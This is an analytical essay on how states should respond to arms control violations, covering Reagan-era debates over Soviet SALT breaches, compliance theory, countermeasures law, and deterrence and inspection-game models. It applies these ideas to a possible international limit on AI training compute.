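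Robert McFarlane, who had succeeded Clark as national security adviser, spoke about the decision on the same day. A group of senators quoted his remarks back to Reagan in September, in the U.S. Senate's *Letter to the President From Senate on Soviet Arms Control Violations* (1985). McFarlane told the Soviet Union to "get back in compliance, or you can expect compensating measures to be taken". He also said that noncompliance "does entail costs", but he put security first: "the basic criterion must be assuring the security of the United States".

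The senators, who described themselves as loyal Reagan supporters, wanted him to do more. They urged him to withdraw selectively from the provisions that the Soviet Union was violating and to withhold final approval for scrapping Poseidon submarines, the older class that included the boat in question. They also proposed that he combine his responses in a single "Arms Control Compliance Supplemental", a funding request separate from the ordinary defence budget.

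### Weinberger's package

The assessment that Reagan had ordered came from Weinberger in two parts. According to the State Department's *SDI and Strategic Modernization* record, the New York Times printed Weinberger's letter covering the first part in full on 16 November, three days before Reagan met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva. The secret second part came after the summit. In it, he proposed an Arms Control Compliance Act of 1986 along the lines the senators had suggested, according to the letter and memorandum from Weinberger to President Reagan.

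His staff and the armed services had reviewed nearly 30 possible responses. Weinberger rejected most of them after applying five criteria. A response had to:

- matter enough militarily to impose costs that the Soviet Union would have avoided by complying scrupulously;
- be affordable;
- show that the United States would not accept a double standard;
- allow the United States to return to full compliance if Soviet behaviour justified it;
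- look like an answer to Soviet violations, and not like an attempt to recover money that Congress had cut from the defence budget.

The requirement to impose avoidable costs is weaker than a requirement to punish. If a violation is worth 10 units to the Soviet Union, a response that does 6 units of harm leaves it 4 ahead, one that does 10 leaves it even, and one that does 14 leaves it 4 worse off than if it had complied. All three meet the requirement, because the Soviet Union could have avoided the harm by complying, but only the third punishes it. To be sure of punishing, Weinberger would have had to estimate the Soviet gain and impose a larger loss.

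The requirement that the United States be able to reverse its response is suited to a corrective policy but poorly suited to punishment, because the violator could end the penalty by stopping the violation. Weinberger wanted Soviet leaders to "pay the price", but one advantage he listed for his package was that the United States could undo every measure that broke the SALT limits.

He recommended four measures and put their total cost at about half a billion dollars. The individual estimates add up to between $487 million and $553 million, excluding encryption, whose cost he had not yet worked out. He presented the measures as one package, but they would have served different purposes.

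| Measure | Cost | Within treaty limits? | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve two Poseidon submarines due for dismantling in 1986 | $334–400 million | No | Corrective |
| Replace 50 Minuteman II missiles with Minuteman III | $33 million | No | Offsetting or punitive, depending on the Soviet gain |
| Encrypt data from American missile tests | Not yet estimated | No | Offsetting, by matching |
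| Expand research on defences against biological and chemical weapons | $120 million | Yes | Offsetting |

The submarines accounted for about 70 per cent of the estimated cost and would have added nothing to American forces for some time. The navy would have removed their nuclear fuel and maintained their systems so that it could overhaul them later. The president could then have returned them to service, converted them to another use or scrapped them after all. Weinberger suggested that they might become launch platforms for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's missile defence research programme. He expected this to worry the Soviet Union and give the United States "significant leverage". The two submarines would have been useful for bargaining, although without fuel they could not have cancelled a Soviet advantage.

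Replacing Minuteman II missiles with Minuteman IIIs would have had a quicker effect. A Minuteman II carried one warhead and a Minuteman III could carry three, so the exchange could have added 100 warheads for about $330,000 each. The price was low because the Minuteman IIIs were already in storage. The senators had written of an initial Soviet deployment of 200 single-warhead SS-25s, although some or all of these would have replaced older missiles. Without an estimate of what the Soviet Union had gained from that deployment, nobody could say whether 100 American warheads would be too few to offset the gain, enough or more than enough.

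Encrypting American missile test signals would have answered the Soviet Union in kind. Each side learned about the other's missiles partly by intercepting signals from their test flights, and SALT II forbade encryption that impeded verification. The Soviet Union was now encrypting nearly everything. If the United States did the same, both sides would be equally ignorant, but American analysts would know no more about Soviet missiles than before. When a violation consists of hiding something, matching it restores equality but does not recover the information the injured state has lost. It may even leave both sides less safe, since planners who cannot see a rival's tests tend to assume the worst.

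The research on biological and chemical defences was the clearest offset. Weinberger wanted scientists to study the agents that the Soviet Union was believed to be developing, including some that might defeat existing American protective equipment, and to find antidotes and better protection. He did not want the United States to produce biological weapons. This research also depended less on proof of Soviet guilt than the other measures did. The administration had accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins, known as "yellow rain", in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan, but Roberts recalls that it failed to persuade many friendly governments, some of which concluded they could not trust American evidence. Even if that accusation was wrong, protective research would still have been worthwhile, because the secret Soviet biological weapons programme was real.

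Weinberger thought the Soviet Union would most probably respond by refusing to dismantle older launchers, which would keep its forces slightly larger than SALT allowed. He did not expect a surge in Soviet forces, because the Soviet Union could already destroy its targets in the United States and would get more military value by spending the money elsewhere.

This was a reasonable answer to people who feared an arms race, but it weakened Weinberger's case for the package. If many more Soviet missiles would barely change what the Soviet Union could do to the United States, it is hard to see why 100 more American warheads would be a serious penalty for the Soviet Union. He could have replied that Soviet leaders took such numbers more seriously than Americans did, or that they particularly feared SDI. In that case the penalty depended more on how Soviet leaders perceived the measures than on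 their military value.

### Crowe's objection

Admiral William Crowe, who had become chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in October, wanted no special package. In *Response to Soviet Violation Policy*, a memorandum to Weinberger dated 26 November, Crowe (1985) wrote that the administration had designed its strategic weapons modernisation programme and SDI "with full recognition of past and foreseeable Soviet violations". The Chiefs believed that the United States would be responding properly and effectively if Congress fully funded both and continued to modernise conventional forces.

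Congress was cutting the defence budget, and Crowe feared that new measures would take money from programmes the military needed more. He acknowledged "the temptation to express US anger in a dramatic fashion" but said the Chiefs could not support extra programmes, even those with some military use, at the expense of long-term modernisation. If Congress provided more money, he wanted it spent first on restoring the modernisation programme. The Chiefs had endorsed an American proposal to halve strategic arsenals on the assumption that this programme would survive almost intact, so if it were cut, Reagan could also have lost their support for the arms reductions he wanted.

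Crowe was thinking about the military balance, and his argument is strong on those terms. A force designed to cope with cheating does not need an addition each time the other side cheats. The safeguards that the Joint Chiefs demanded with the 1963 test ban rested on similar reasoning. A properly funded submarine or bomber programme would also plausibly have done more for American security than two defuelled Poseidons.

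The argument is much weaker for deterrence. The United States wanted the modernisation whether or not the Soviet Union complied, as it had wanted the B-1 and Trident programmes in 1972, so Soviet leaders could cheat without facing anything new. To deal with this problem, Weinberger insisted on penalties that the Soviet Union could avoid by complying.

Crowe's proposal could have met the same test if Congress was about to cut the modernisation programme and restored it because of Soviet violations. The restored part would then have been a penalty that the Soviet Union brought on itself. Crowe argued that restoring the programmes would send a strong signal to the Soviet Union and to American allies. But the Pentagon had wanted the money anyway, so a Soviet official could easily have concluded that the violations were a pretext. Weinberger tried to avoid that impression by choosing measures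 outside the normal budget, though they were less useful militarily. A violator learns less about the consequences of cheating when the penalty resembles something the injured state would like to do for its own reasons.

Weinberger saw Crowe's memorandum on 27 November and underlined the sentence that opposed additional responses at the expense of modernisation. His recommendation to Reagan does not mention it, but the supplementary request would have met Crowe's condition on paper, since Weinberger insisted that the money not come from the rest of the defence budget. Crowe still had grounds for concern because Congress was passing the Gramm-Rudman law, which threatened automatic spending cuts if the federal deficit exceeded set targets. The half a billion dollars would have counted towards the deficit even as a supplementary request.

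### Whether impunity invites larger violations

Weinberger justified the extra expense as a way to prevent future violations. He told Reagan that earlier administrations had failed to respond forcefully, and that this had encouraged the Soviet Union to violate agreements more often and in more important ways. If the United States held back again, he warned, Soviet planners would prepare "future violations of increasing scope and gravity". He hoped a firm response would prevent violations even of treaties that the two countries had not yet negotiated, a benefit larger than the harm the current violations had done to the United States.

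Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) give this view some support. In *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, they conclude that the likelihood of detection did not deter the Soviet Union from building its radar near Krasnoyarsk, because it expected an American response it could accept. Iklé had described nearly the same calculation in 1961.

Weinberger's claim of a rising trend is less well supported. The Reagan administration brought charges on evidence that its predecessors had judged differently, so the number of accusations could grow without a change in Soviet conduct. Better measurements discredited at least one charge, that Soviet underground tests had probably exceeded the agreed limit. Even a real increase would not show that American restraint had caused it. The Soviet Union was replacing much of its missile force in these years and may have broken limits that got in the way,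 with little thought to how the United States had responded to earlier violations.

If Weinberger was right, even violations with no military effect required a response. Reagan formally took the same position. "Strict compliance with all provisions of arms control agreements is fundamental," he declared, and he repeated the sentence in an early 1987 directive, which the State Department's *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* reprints. He argued that violations undermined both the security that existing agreements provided and the confidence that future ones depended on.

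The violations listed in that directive show how far the principle could extend. The Soviet Union had withheld some of the information it had promised to give about a military exercise in 1981, which broke a political commitment but not a treaty. Its underground nuclear tests had released radioactive material that drifted across its borders, which violated the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Neither breach brought an obvious military advantage. The leaks probably resulted from carelessness, and American underground tests had leaked too. A severe penalty for the leaks would have been hard to defend to allies and might only have led Soviet leaders to test deeper underground.

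In practice the administration reported such breaches to Congress and protested to the Soviet government, which was sensible. Supporters of tough penalties sometimes overlook that a state expecting the same penalty for one forbidden missile as for 100 may as well build 100 once it has decided to cheat. A government that wants to punish every breach therefore has to respond mildly to the smallest ones, so that it can still deter the worst with harsher penalties.

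On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would base its forces on the Soviet threat and no longer on the SALT limits. He later gave the continuing pattern of Soviet violations as his main reason. In July, US representatives said that, unless the threat changed significantly, the United States would not deploy more strategic missiles and bombers, or more missile warheads, than the Soviet Union. This promise to stop at equality, however, was better suited to offsetting the violations than to punishing them.

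## The case for aiming at a return to compliance

When Reagan abandoned the SALT limits, he freed American forces from them but did nothing to bring the Soviet Union back into compliance. People who think a response should restore compliance would call that a failure, however well the response protects the injured state or hurts the violator. A state signs an arms control agreement to obtain the other side's restraint, and it may go without that restraint indefinitely if it only offsets the violation or imposes a penalty the violator is willing to bear.

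Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, turned this view into a general account of why states break treaties and what brings them back into compliance. Abram Chayes had been the State Department's legal adviser under Kennedy, and Antonia Handler Chayes an under secretary of the Air Force under Carter. They conceded that nobody can measure how well states comply in general. Iraq, for example, had respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait, and there is no obvious way to score that record. It is therefore an assumption that states usually keep their treaties, as is the opposing view that they break them when it suits them. Chayes and Chayes chose the first assumption because they found it more useful for improving compliance.

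They also thought it plausible that most governments intend to comply. Governments save effort by following a rule they have already accepted instead of reassessing its disadvantages every month. They have usually spent years shaping the treaty to suit their interests, and their officials feel some obligation to obey the law. None of this guarantees compliance in a particular case, but if most governments intend to comply, most breaches must have some cause other than a decision to cheat.

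### Ambiguity, capacity and delay

Many disputes arise because the treaty is unclear. In SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to convert launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but they could not agree on what "heavy" meant. On the last day of the talks, the American delegation announced a definition that the Soviets had refused to accept. When the Soviet Union later deployed the SS-19, a much larger missile than the one it replaced, American officials had a grievance but could not show a violation. More detail helps only up to a point. START was the size of a telephone book, compared with two or three pages for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, but Chayes and Chayes warned that precise rules also create loopholes.

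Other breaches happen because a government cannot do what it promised. Any state can refrain from exploding nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but complying with many treaties requires money, expertise or control over private companies. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half the members had fully reported their consumption of those chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help to collect the figures.

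Delay is the third cause. START gave the parties seven years to make their reductions, and a check in any one year of such a process can give a misleading picture of whether a state will eventually comply.

A penalty does little about these causes, since it cannot clarify a vague clause or train a statistician. Chayes and Chayes added that military and economic sanctions are expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful effect, so governments seldom use them. They preferred better ways to settle disputes over meaning, technical and financial help, and more openness about each party's conduct, and they reserved coercion for egregious cases. If a state's conduct still looks suspicious, they argued, the other parties should press it to explain itself and test each explanation. An innocent state can clear its name this way, while a guilty one eventually runs out of excuses and must either comply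 or openly defy the treaty.

Their main arms control example was the Krasnoyarsk radar. The United States raised the issue in 1983. For years the Soviet government insisted that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but it then admitted the violation and agreed to eliminate the radar. The law of treaties allows a state to suspend an agreement after a material breach, but the United States kept the ABM Treaty in force throughout. American officials had gone beyond persuasion, however, by making progress on future agreements depend on the radar.

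The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the country, but the Soviet Union had earlier built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and the United States did not object. Some observers thought this encouraged Soviet planners to choose Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. If so, American officials should have complained earlier, but that does not mean they should have imposed a penalty.

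The weakest part of the argument is the claim that governments rarely break treaties on purpose. Chayes and Chayes based it largely on "a passing familiarity with foreign affairs". They considered every American charge against the Soviet Union contestable except the one about Krasnoyarsk. Yet in 1992, the year before they published, President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the secret Soviet biological weapons programme. Neither vague treaty wording nor a shortage of skilled officials can explain a breach on that scale.

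### The Standing Consultative Commission

The United States and the Soviet Union tried this approach in the Standing Consultative Commission long before this scholarly debate. At the first session of their strategic arms talks in 1969, both sides thought a permanent joint body would probably be useful. According to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), the body was meant to resolve problems that would inevitably arise and so make the agreements more viable.

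The Commission began meeting in Geneva in 1973. Each country sent a commissioner, a deputy and whatever experts it needed, and either country could call a special session. The delegations discussed suspected violations and "situations which may be considered ambiguous", so an official could ask about an odd new silo without accusing anyone of cheating. Nobody could rule on a dispute, so the two sides settled a question when they both accepted an explanation, a change of conduct or a clearer rule.

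The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) includes testimony from Sidney Graybeal, the first American commissioner. He listed eight questions that the United States had raised and five that the Soviet Union had raised. He considered only one Soviet complaint legitimate, that American shelters over Minuteman silos hid them from satellites. Graybeal valued the privacy of the commission's meetings because it let the two sides clear up ambiguities before outsiders concluded that somebody had cheated. He also wanted officials to raise questions as soon as they had the facts, since delay bred suspicion and might tempt the Soviet Union to test American resolve.

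A dispute in 1976 shows the process at its best. SALT I allowed the Soviet Union to have more than 740 missile launchers on submarines, up to a maximum of 950, if it dismantled an older launcher for each additional one. The Commission had written detailed rules for the dismantling. By early 1976 the Soviet Union had to dismantle 51 launchers, and American officials could see that it would be late. Before the Americans could raise the matter, Soviet officials admitted that they had not finished dismantling 41 of them. They expected to finish by 1 June, and they accepted an American demand that no more submarines with replacement launchers begin sea trials before then. They met both conditions.

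This response was almost purely corrective. The American side knew what work remained, had a date for its completion, and lifted its one restriction when the work was done. The pause in sea trials also limited what the Soviet Union could gain from the delay, since it could otherwise have put more new launchers to sea while the old ones still stood. But this was an easy case, because the Soviet Union had its own reasons to finish. The old launchers had little value, and the Soviet navy wanted its new submarines. An advocate of punishment would also point out that the Soviet Union faced almost no penalty for being late.

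Consultation could also work without a confession. American analysts noticed that a Soviet air-defence radar seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles, which might have been a first step towards a forbidden missile defence. Soviet officials denied that they had tested the radar for this purpose, but the tracking stopped soon after the United States raised the subject. A government can back down more easily when it can do so in private and without admitting guilt. But private correction does little to deter other governments, because they never hear about it.

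The Commission's usefulness also depended on whether the two governments wanted it to be useful. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, describes it as particularly active under Carter and heavily downplayed in Reagan's first term, when public accusations of cheating made useful discussion harder. In 1984 John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists still saw no compliance dispute that seemed beyond resolution. Podvig and Woolf studied three disputes, two of which the parties resolved, and concluded that the outcome often depends more on politics than on technical questions. In their view, the most important factor is whether both governments still see arms control as a way to protect their security. Consultation is therefore likely to be weakest when relations are bad, which is also when a government has most reason to cheat.

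### Countermeasures in international law

International law also treats a return to compliance as the proper aim of at least some kinds of response. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, completed its articles on states' responsibility for breaking their obligations. Articles 49 to 51 deal with *countermeasures*, in which an injured state temporarily stops performing an obligation it owes to the violator.

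Under Article 49, a state may take countermeasures only to induce the violator to meet its obligations, including those to stop the breach and repair the injury. As far as possible, the state must choose measures that allow it to resume meeting its own obligations later. The experts explained in their commentary that countermeasures are meant to achieve compliance, not to punish. Article 50 prohibits some countermeasures, such as using force or violating fundamental human rights.

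Article 51 requires countermeasures to be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake. The law treats a return to compliance as the purpose of countermeasures, but it does not let the injured state increase the pressure until the violator gives in. If the injury is small and the violator is stubborn, a lawful countermeasure may be too weak to work.

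These rules apply only to acts that would otherwise be illegal. The United States relied on them in 2023 when it withheld information it owed Russia under the New START treaty. A state that never promised to sell grain to the violator can stop selling it as a punishment without relying on these rules.

### Shallow and deep agreements

The main objection to the Chayes view is that it draws a general lesson from easy treaties. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that states usually comply and that enforcement is rare, but doubted that this made enforcement unnecessary. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds few in either. She concludes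 that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that the orchestras with fewer rehearsals have switched to easier pieces.

Governments choose which treaties to join, and they rarely spend years negotiating rules that they expect everyone to break. A high rate of compliance may therefore mean only that they chose undemanding rules. Chayes and Chayes cited a survey by the political scientist Robert Keohane, which found only 40 interesting cases in 200 years in which the United States seriously considered breaking an inconvenient commitment. The low number could be evidence of good faith, or of care in avoiding inconvenient commitments.

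Downs and colleagues called an agreement *deep* if it requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. A limit of 40 submarines is shallow for a state that would have built 41 and deep for one that would have built 60. The second state has much more to gain by cheating, so deterring it takes the threat of a heavier punishment. Downs and colleagues also showed this with a model of repeated tariff cuts.

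The SALT agreements fit this account well. SALT I froze the number of land-based missile launchers at about the existing level. SALT II would have let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads grow by 40 per cent between its signing and 1985, and the total number of nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent. Podvig and Woolf likewise judge that some of these treaties confirmed forces the two countries would probably have chosen anyway. Good compliance with such limits, and the quiet settlement of disputes over them, is therefore weak evidence of how states would behave under stricter ones. Drawing on the same article, the political scientist Xinyuan Dai writes that some US-Soviet agreements also held partly because each side expected a dramatic violation to be punished, although the treaties did not provide for punishment.

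INF and START are harder to explain because neither treaty contained penalties, yet START cut delivery vehicles by about 30 per cent and warheads by about 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues replied that the cuts look deep only in comparison with the plans of a Soviet system that was about to disappear. That is reasonable, since relations had improved before the two sides agreed to the cuts. But it also makes their theory hard to refute, because they can answer any example of a demanding treaty kept without punishment by saying that the states no longer wanted the weapons.

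They had better evidence from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set strict limits on warships. Japan broke the rules systematically and often secretly. Its cruiser *Atago*, for example, was 20 per cent heavier than announced. Consultation would probably not have solved this, because Japan understood the limits and could obey them. Some of their other examples are weaker. Two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the 33,000-ton limit, but the United States relied on a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack. The battleship *Yamato* was 95 per cent heavier than Japan announced, but Japan began building it in 1937, after leaving the treaty.

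Chayes and Chayes had answered part of this objection in advance. They accepted that treaties often begin with weak obligations, but saw this as a way to reach stronger ones. In 1985 governments promised only to cooperate on research and policy to protect the ozone layer. Two years later, when the science was clearer, they agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main chemicals damaging it, and in 1990 to eliminate them. A demand for full elimination in 1985 might have produced no treaty. Downs and colleagues were not persuaded, because most of the reductions had come before governments ratified the Protocol, and economists had found that polluters were willing to make them voluntarily.

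Both sides also cited the reduction in oil pollution from ships as support. From 1954, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge on a voyage, but inspectors could not watch every captain, and compliance was poor. In 1978 governments agreed to require separate ballast tanks on new tankers, which kept oil out of the water they discharged. Almost all owners complied. Chayes and Chayes credited a rule that officials could easily check. Downs and colleagues pointed out that ports could also turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The two explanations are compatible, since ports could impose that penalty only because inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks.

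Chayes and Chayes allowed coercion against egregious violators, and Downs and colleagues conceded that new technology, changing prices and new ideas had done more for cooperation than dispute resolution and enforcement combined. Their remaining disagreement was about what governments should prepare for when they negotiate stricter limits. Downs and his colleagues have the stronger case here, because a state that has given up something valuable may want it back even if the treaty is clear and its officials are competent.

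### How deep an AI limit would be

An AI limit as strict as MIRI's would be a very deep agreement, because it would hold new models to far less compute than GPT-4 needed, while without a treaty American and Chinese developers would keep training much larger ones. A state that secretly exceeded the limit could hope to gain a large advantage over a rival that obeyed it.

A looser ceiling might start out shallow. Suppose the parties set it at ten times the largest training run anyone has planned. At first nobody would have a reason to break it, and compliance would probably be perfect. If the largest runs then tripled in size every year, developers would reach the ceiling in a little over two years, and the limit would begin to require a real sacrifice. The parties could use those two years to train inspectors and settle definitions, as Chayes and Chayes would recommend, but they would learn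 little about whether the limit would hold after that.

An AI limit would also resemble an environmental treaty, because governments would have to control companies as well as themselves. A regulator might miss a training run that exceeded the limit, or a developer might argue that further training of an existing model does not count towards its original total. A body like the Standing Consultative Commission could deal with many such cases. It would have much less influence over a government that deliberately trained a model past the limit to get ahead of its rival, unless that government expected to lose more than it gained.

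Both governments would be less tempted to exceed a training limit if they came to believe that doing so endangered their own country. Each would then mainly need assurance that the other was complying too. Neither Trump nor Xi has publicly endorsed a limit on those grounds, so negotiators would be unwise to design one that depends on persuasion alone.

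## Does cancelling the gain deter cheating?

Negotiators who cannot rely on persuasion need to know how much a government must expect to lose before it decides against cheating. Six quantities matter:

- *G*, the gain from cheating if nobody responds;
- *c*, the cost of cheating, including the cost of hiding it;
- *p*, the chance that the injured state detects the violation;
- *s*, the share of the gain that an offset cancels;
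- *P*, any penalty the injured state adds;
- *V*, what the violator loses if the agreement ends because of the violation.

*G*, *c*, *P* and *V* are in the same unit, while *p* and *s* are fractions between 0 and 1. A cheater pays *c* and collects *G* whatever happens next. With probability *p* the injured state finds out, and the cheater then loses *sG* to the offset, *P* to the penalty and *V* if the agreement ends. On average, cheating leaves it better off than complying by *G* − *c* − *p*(*sG* + *P* + *V*). A government that goes by averages will therefore comply when

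*p*(*sG* + *P* + *V*) > *G* − *c*

Suppose the gain is 100 and cheating costs 10, so an undetected cheater is 90 ahead. The table gives the amount that *P* and *V* together must exceed.

| | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset cancels the whole gain | 0 | 80 | 350 |
| Offset cancels 60 per cent | 40 | 120 | 390 |
| No offset | 100 | 180 | 450 |

If the injured state detects nine violations in ten and fully offsets those it finds, the cheater keeps its gain of 100 one time in ten. The average gain of 10 just covers the cheater's outlay of 10, so even a tiny penalty is enough to deter it. If the state detects half of violations, the cheater keeps an average of 50 and nets 40 after the outlay. The state can penalize it only half the time, so the penalty must exceed 80 to deter cheating. If the state detects one violation in five, the cheater nets 70 on average, and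 the penalty must exceed 350, three and a half times the gain it sought.

Few offsets cancel the whole gain from a violation, if only because they take effect late. If a violation brings equal benefits each year for ten years and the offset takes effect after four, the violator keeps 40 per cent of the gain. Cheating then benefits the violator even when detection is very good, unless it also stands to lose something worth that remaining 40 per cent.

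That shortfall adds 40 to the requirement whatever the chance of detection, while raising the chance of detection from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the requirement by 270. An injured state with poor intelligence should therefore usually spend its next dollar on improving it. A state that already detects nearly every violation would do better to speed up its response.

If the cheater faces no penalty and loses nothing when the agreement ends, a full offset deters only if (1 − *p*)*G* is less than *c*, meaning that what the cheater keeps on average by escaping notice is less than the cost of cheating. The injured state can therefore also deter by making violations more expensive. Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, studied this effect at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, while diplomats were negotiating START.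 They assumed that the Soviet Union would do all it could to keep inspectors from finding anything. Inspections might still deter it, because hiding missiles from both inspectors and satellites would cost more than hiding them from satellites alone. With detection at 0.5, a full offset deters on its own once cheating costs more than 50.

Lippitz and Strait also assumed that a cheating government chooses how large its violation will be. Each additional missile is worth less to a military planner than the one before, so a higher cost of concealment may lead a government to hide 20 missiles instead of 100. A state harmed by the violation that cares mainly about the military balance could count the smaller violation as a success.

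### What the agreement is worth to the violator

For Iklé's cheater, who reasoned "heads you lose, tails we're even", *V* is zero. If there is also no penalty and cheating costs almost nothing, a full offset leaves the cheater with an average gain of (1 − *p*)*G*. That is more than zero unless detection is certain, so even a 99 per cent chance of detection would not deter cheating.

The result changes if the violator wanted the agreement, because its collapse is also a punishment. If the violator would lose more than 80 from the collapse, a full offset deters cheating without any added penalty when the chance of detection is 50 percent.

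The usual way to put a value on *V* is the *repeated prisoner's dilemma*. In a single round, each of two states does better by arming, whatever the other does, so both arm and end up worse off than if neither had. If they face the same choice every year, each can threaten to stop cooperating after a violation. A state thinking of cheating then has to compare one year's gain with the loss of the other's restraint for many years.

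Let *b* be the yearly benefit a state gets from the agreement, compared with having none. Let *δ* be the weight its leaders give next year's benefits relative to this year's. If *δ* is 0.9, a benefit of 10 next year counts as 9 today. The weight is lower for leaders who are impatient or who expect the agreement to fail anyway. Losing the agreement for good then costs *V* = *bδ*/(1 − *δ*), which at a weight of 0.9 is nine times the yearly benefit. The threat to stop cooperating suffices by itself when

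*pbδ*/(1 − *δ*) > *G* − *c*

To deter a potential cheater who would gain 90, the agreement has to be worth more than 10 a year to them if detection is certain, more than 20 a year if the chance of detection is 50%, and more than 50 a year if it is 20%. Adding a full offset lowers the 20 to about 9 and the 50 to about 39.

The violator loses *V* only if the agreement ends. A response that protects the agreement, like the one Nitze described for the INF Treaty, therefore deters less than one that ends it.

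In a review of the legal scholar Andrew Guzman's *How International Law Works* (2008), Thompson lists three incentives that Guzman thinks lead selfish states to comply. Reciprocity, the fear that others will stop complying too, corresponds to *V*, and retaliation corresponds to *P*. The third is reputation. A state that others distrust has trouble finding partners for later agreements. A violator could lose some of its reputation even if the injured state only offsets the violation, so Iklé's cheater may end up slightly worse off.

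*V* could be large for an AI agreement. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a state that defects improves its chance of winning the AI race, but both sides lose the agreement's protection from catastrophe. The more an agreement reduces the risk of catastrophe, the more a state loses by abandoning it.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) formally models such a case, in which two countries have paused the development of frontier AI. Gan assumes that each country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a secret advance that goes unanswered and 1.0 from an open race. The only response to a violation is to resume development, with no added penalty. A country therefore gains 0.7 by cheating if it is not caught in time. If it is, its payoff falls from 3.2 to 1.0, a loss of 2.2. A 32 per cent chance of timely detection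 (0.7 divided by 2.2) is thus enough to deter cheating.

Cancelling the gain accounts for 0.7 of that loss of 2.2, and losing the agreement accounts for the other 1.5. If the agreement were worth nothing to the violator, detection would have to be certain, as in Iklé's case. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the 32 per cent is not an estimate for any real treaty. He also notes that a country that did cheat at that level of monitoring would succeed 68 per cent of the time. A government that doubts its rival will weigh the odds rationally needs much better monitoring than it would need to deter a rival that does.

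### Dividing by the chance of detection

Dividing both sides of the main condition by *p* shows that a violator's total loss on detection must exceed (*G* − *c*)/*p*. In the example this is 100, 180 or 450, as shown in the bottom row of the table. Economists who study law enforcement have a similar rule, which Jeremy Bentham had essentially worked out by 1789. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) express it in their dictionary entry *law, public enforcement of* as a fine equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection. If a factory's illegal discharge does $1,000 of damage and officials catch one in four, the fine should be $4,000.

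In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) had already applied this reasoning to American courts, which sometimes order a wrongdoer to pay more than the damage it did. They argued that deterrence ordinarily justifies the extra payment only if the wrongdoer had a significant chance of escaping liability. That supports offsetting where detection is nearly certain, because a state that is sure to lose its whole gain has no reason to go to the trouble of cheating, and a penalty would add little deterrence. The case for punishment is strongest for violations that are easy to hide.

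But a treaty needs a different starting figure. A fine based on harm lets the factory pollute whenever its gain is greater than the damage, and Polinsky and Shavell consider this the right result because society gains more than it loses. A state that signs a limit on submarines wants its rival to stay within it, however much the rival values another submarine, so it must base its response on the rival's gain. Downs and colleagues likewise argued in their 1996 article that a punishment must hurt the violator at least as much as the violation could benefit it, but need not resemble the offence or equal the victim's loss. They conceded that matching the offence or the loss would be fairer, but thought fairness "must take a back seat".

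The penalty needed to deter hidden violations conflicts with the international law on countermeasures, which requires them to be commensurate with the injury. If the injury is 100 and the chance of detection is one in five, deterrence requires a loss of more than 450, far more than the law is likely to allow. A government that wants to deter hidden violations lawfully therefore has to impose most of the penalty by withholding things it never promised to provide, such as trade, loans or technology.

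Gary Becker further concluded in 1968 that a state can save money by inspecting less and fining more, because deterrence depends on the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. This is poor advice for rivals of similar strength. A court can bankrupt a polluter, but the United States could not have imposed unlimited losses on the Soviet Union without risking war. Becker also treated the chance of detection as the authorities' choice, but how hard inspectors work may depend on how much cheating they expect.

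### When inspectors respond to expectations

Mathematicians began studying this problem for arms control in the 1960s, and their work grew into a branch of game theory, which *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an *inspection game* as one in which an inspector checks whether another party is meeting a legal obligation that it may have an interest in violating. Both sides choose strategically, and ideally the inspector finds a scheme that leads the other party to comply.

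In a simple version, state A decides each year whether to search a suspect site in state B. Searching lowers A's payoff by 2 units, but it always finds a violation if there is one, which spares A a loss of 40. B gains 90 by cheating in a year without a search. If A does search, a cheating B also loses 180, for a net loss of 90. If B always complied, A would stop searching. B would then cheat, A would start searching again, and B would go back to complying.

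In the only stable outcome, both sides act unpredictably. A searches half the time (90/180), which leaves B indifferent between cheating and complying. B cheats 5 per cent of the time (2/40), which leaves A indifferent about searching. If B's loss doubles to 360, A needs to search only a quarter of the time, which saves it money on inspections. But B still cheats 5 per cent of the time, so the heavier penalty doesn't prevent any violations.

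George Tsebelis, a political scientist, applied this logic to the police in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990). According to Spengler, Becker's conclusion holds if the chance of detection is fixed from outside, but not if inspection and offending depend on each other. The claim in Tsebelis's title is probably too strong, since Pradiptyo rebuilt the game with payoffs based on empirical studies in *Does Punishment Matter?* (2007) and found that harsher punishment may affect offending.

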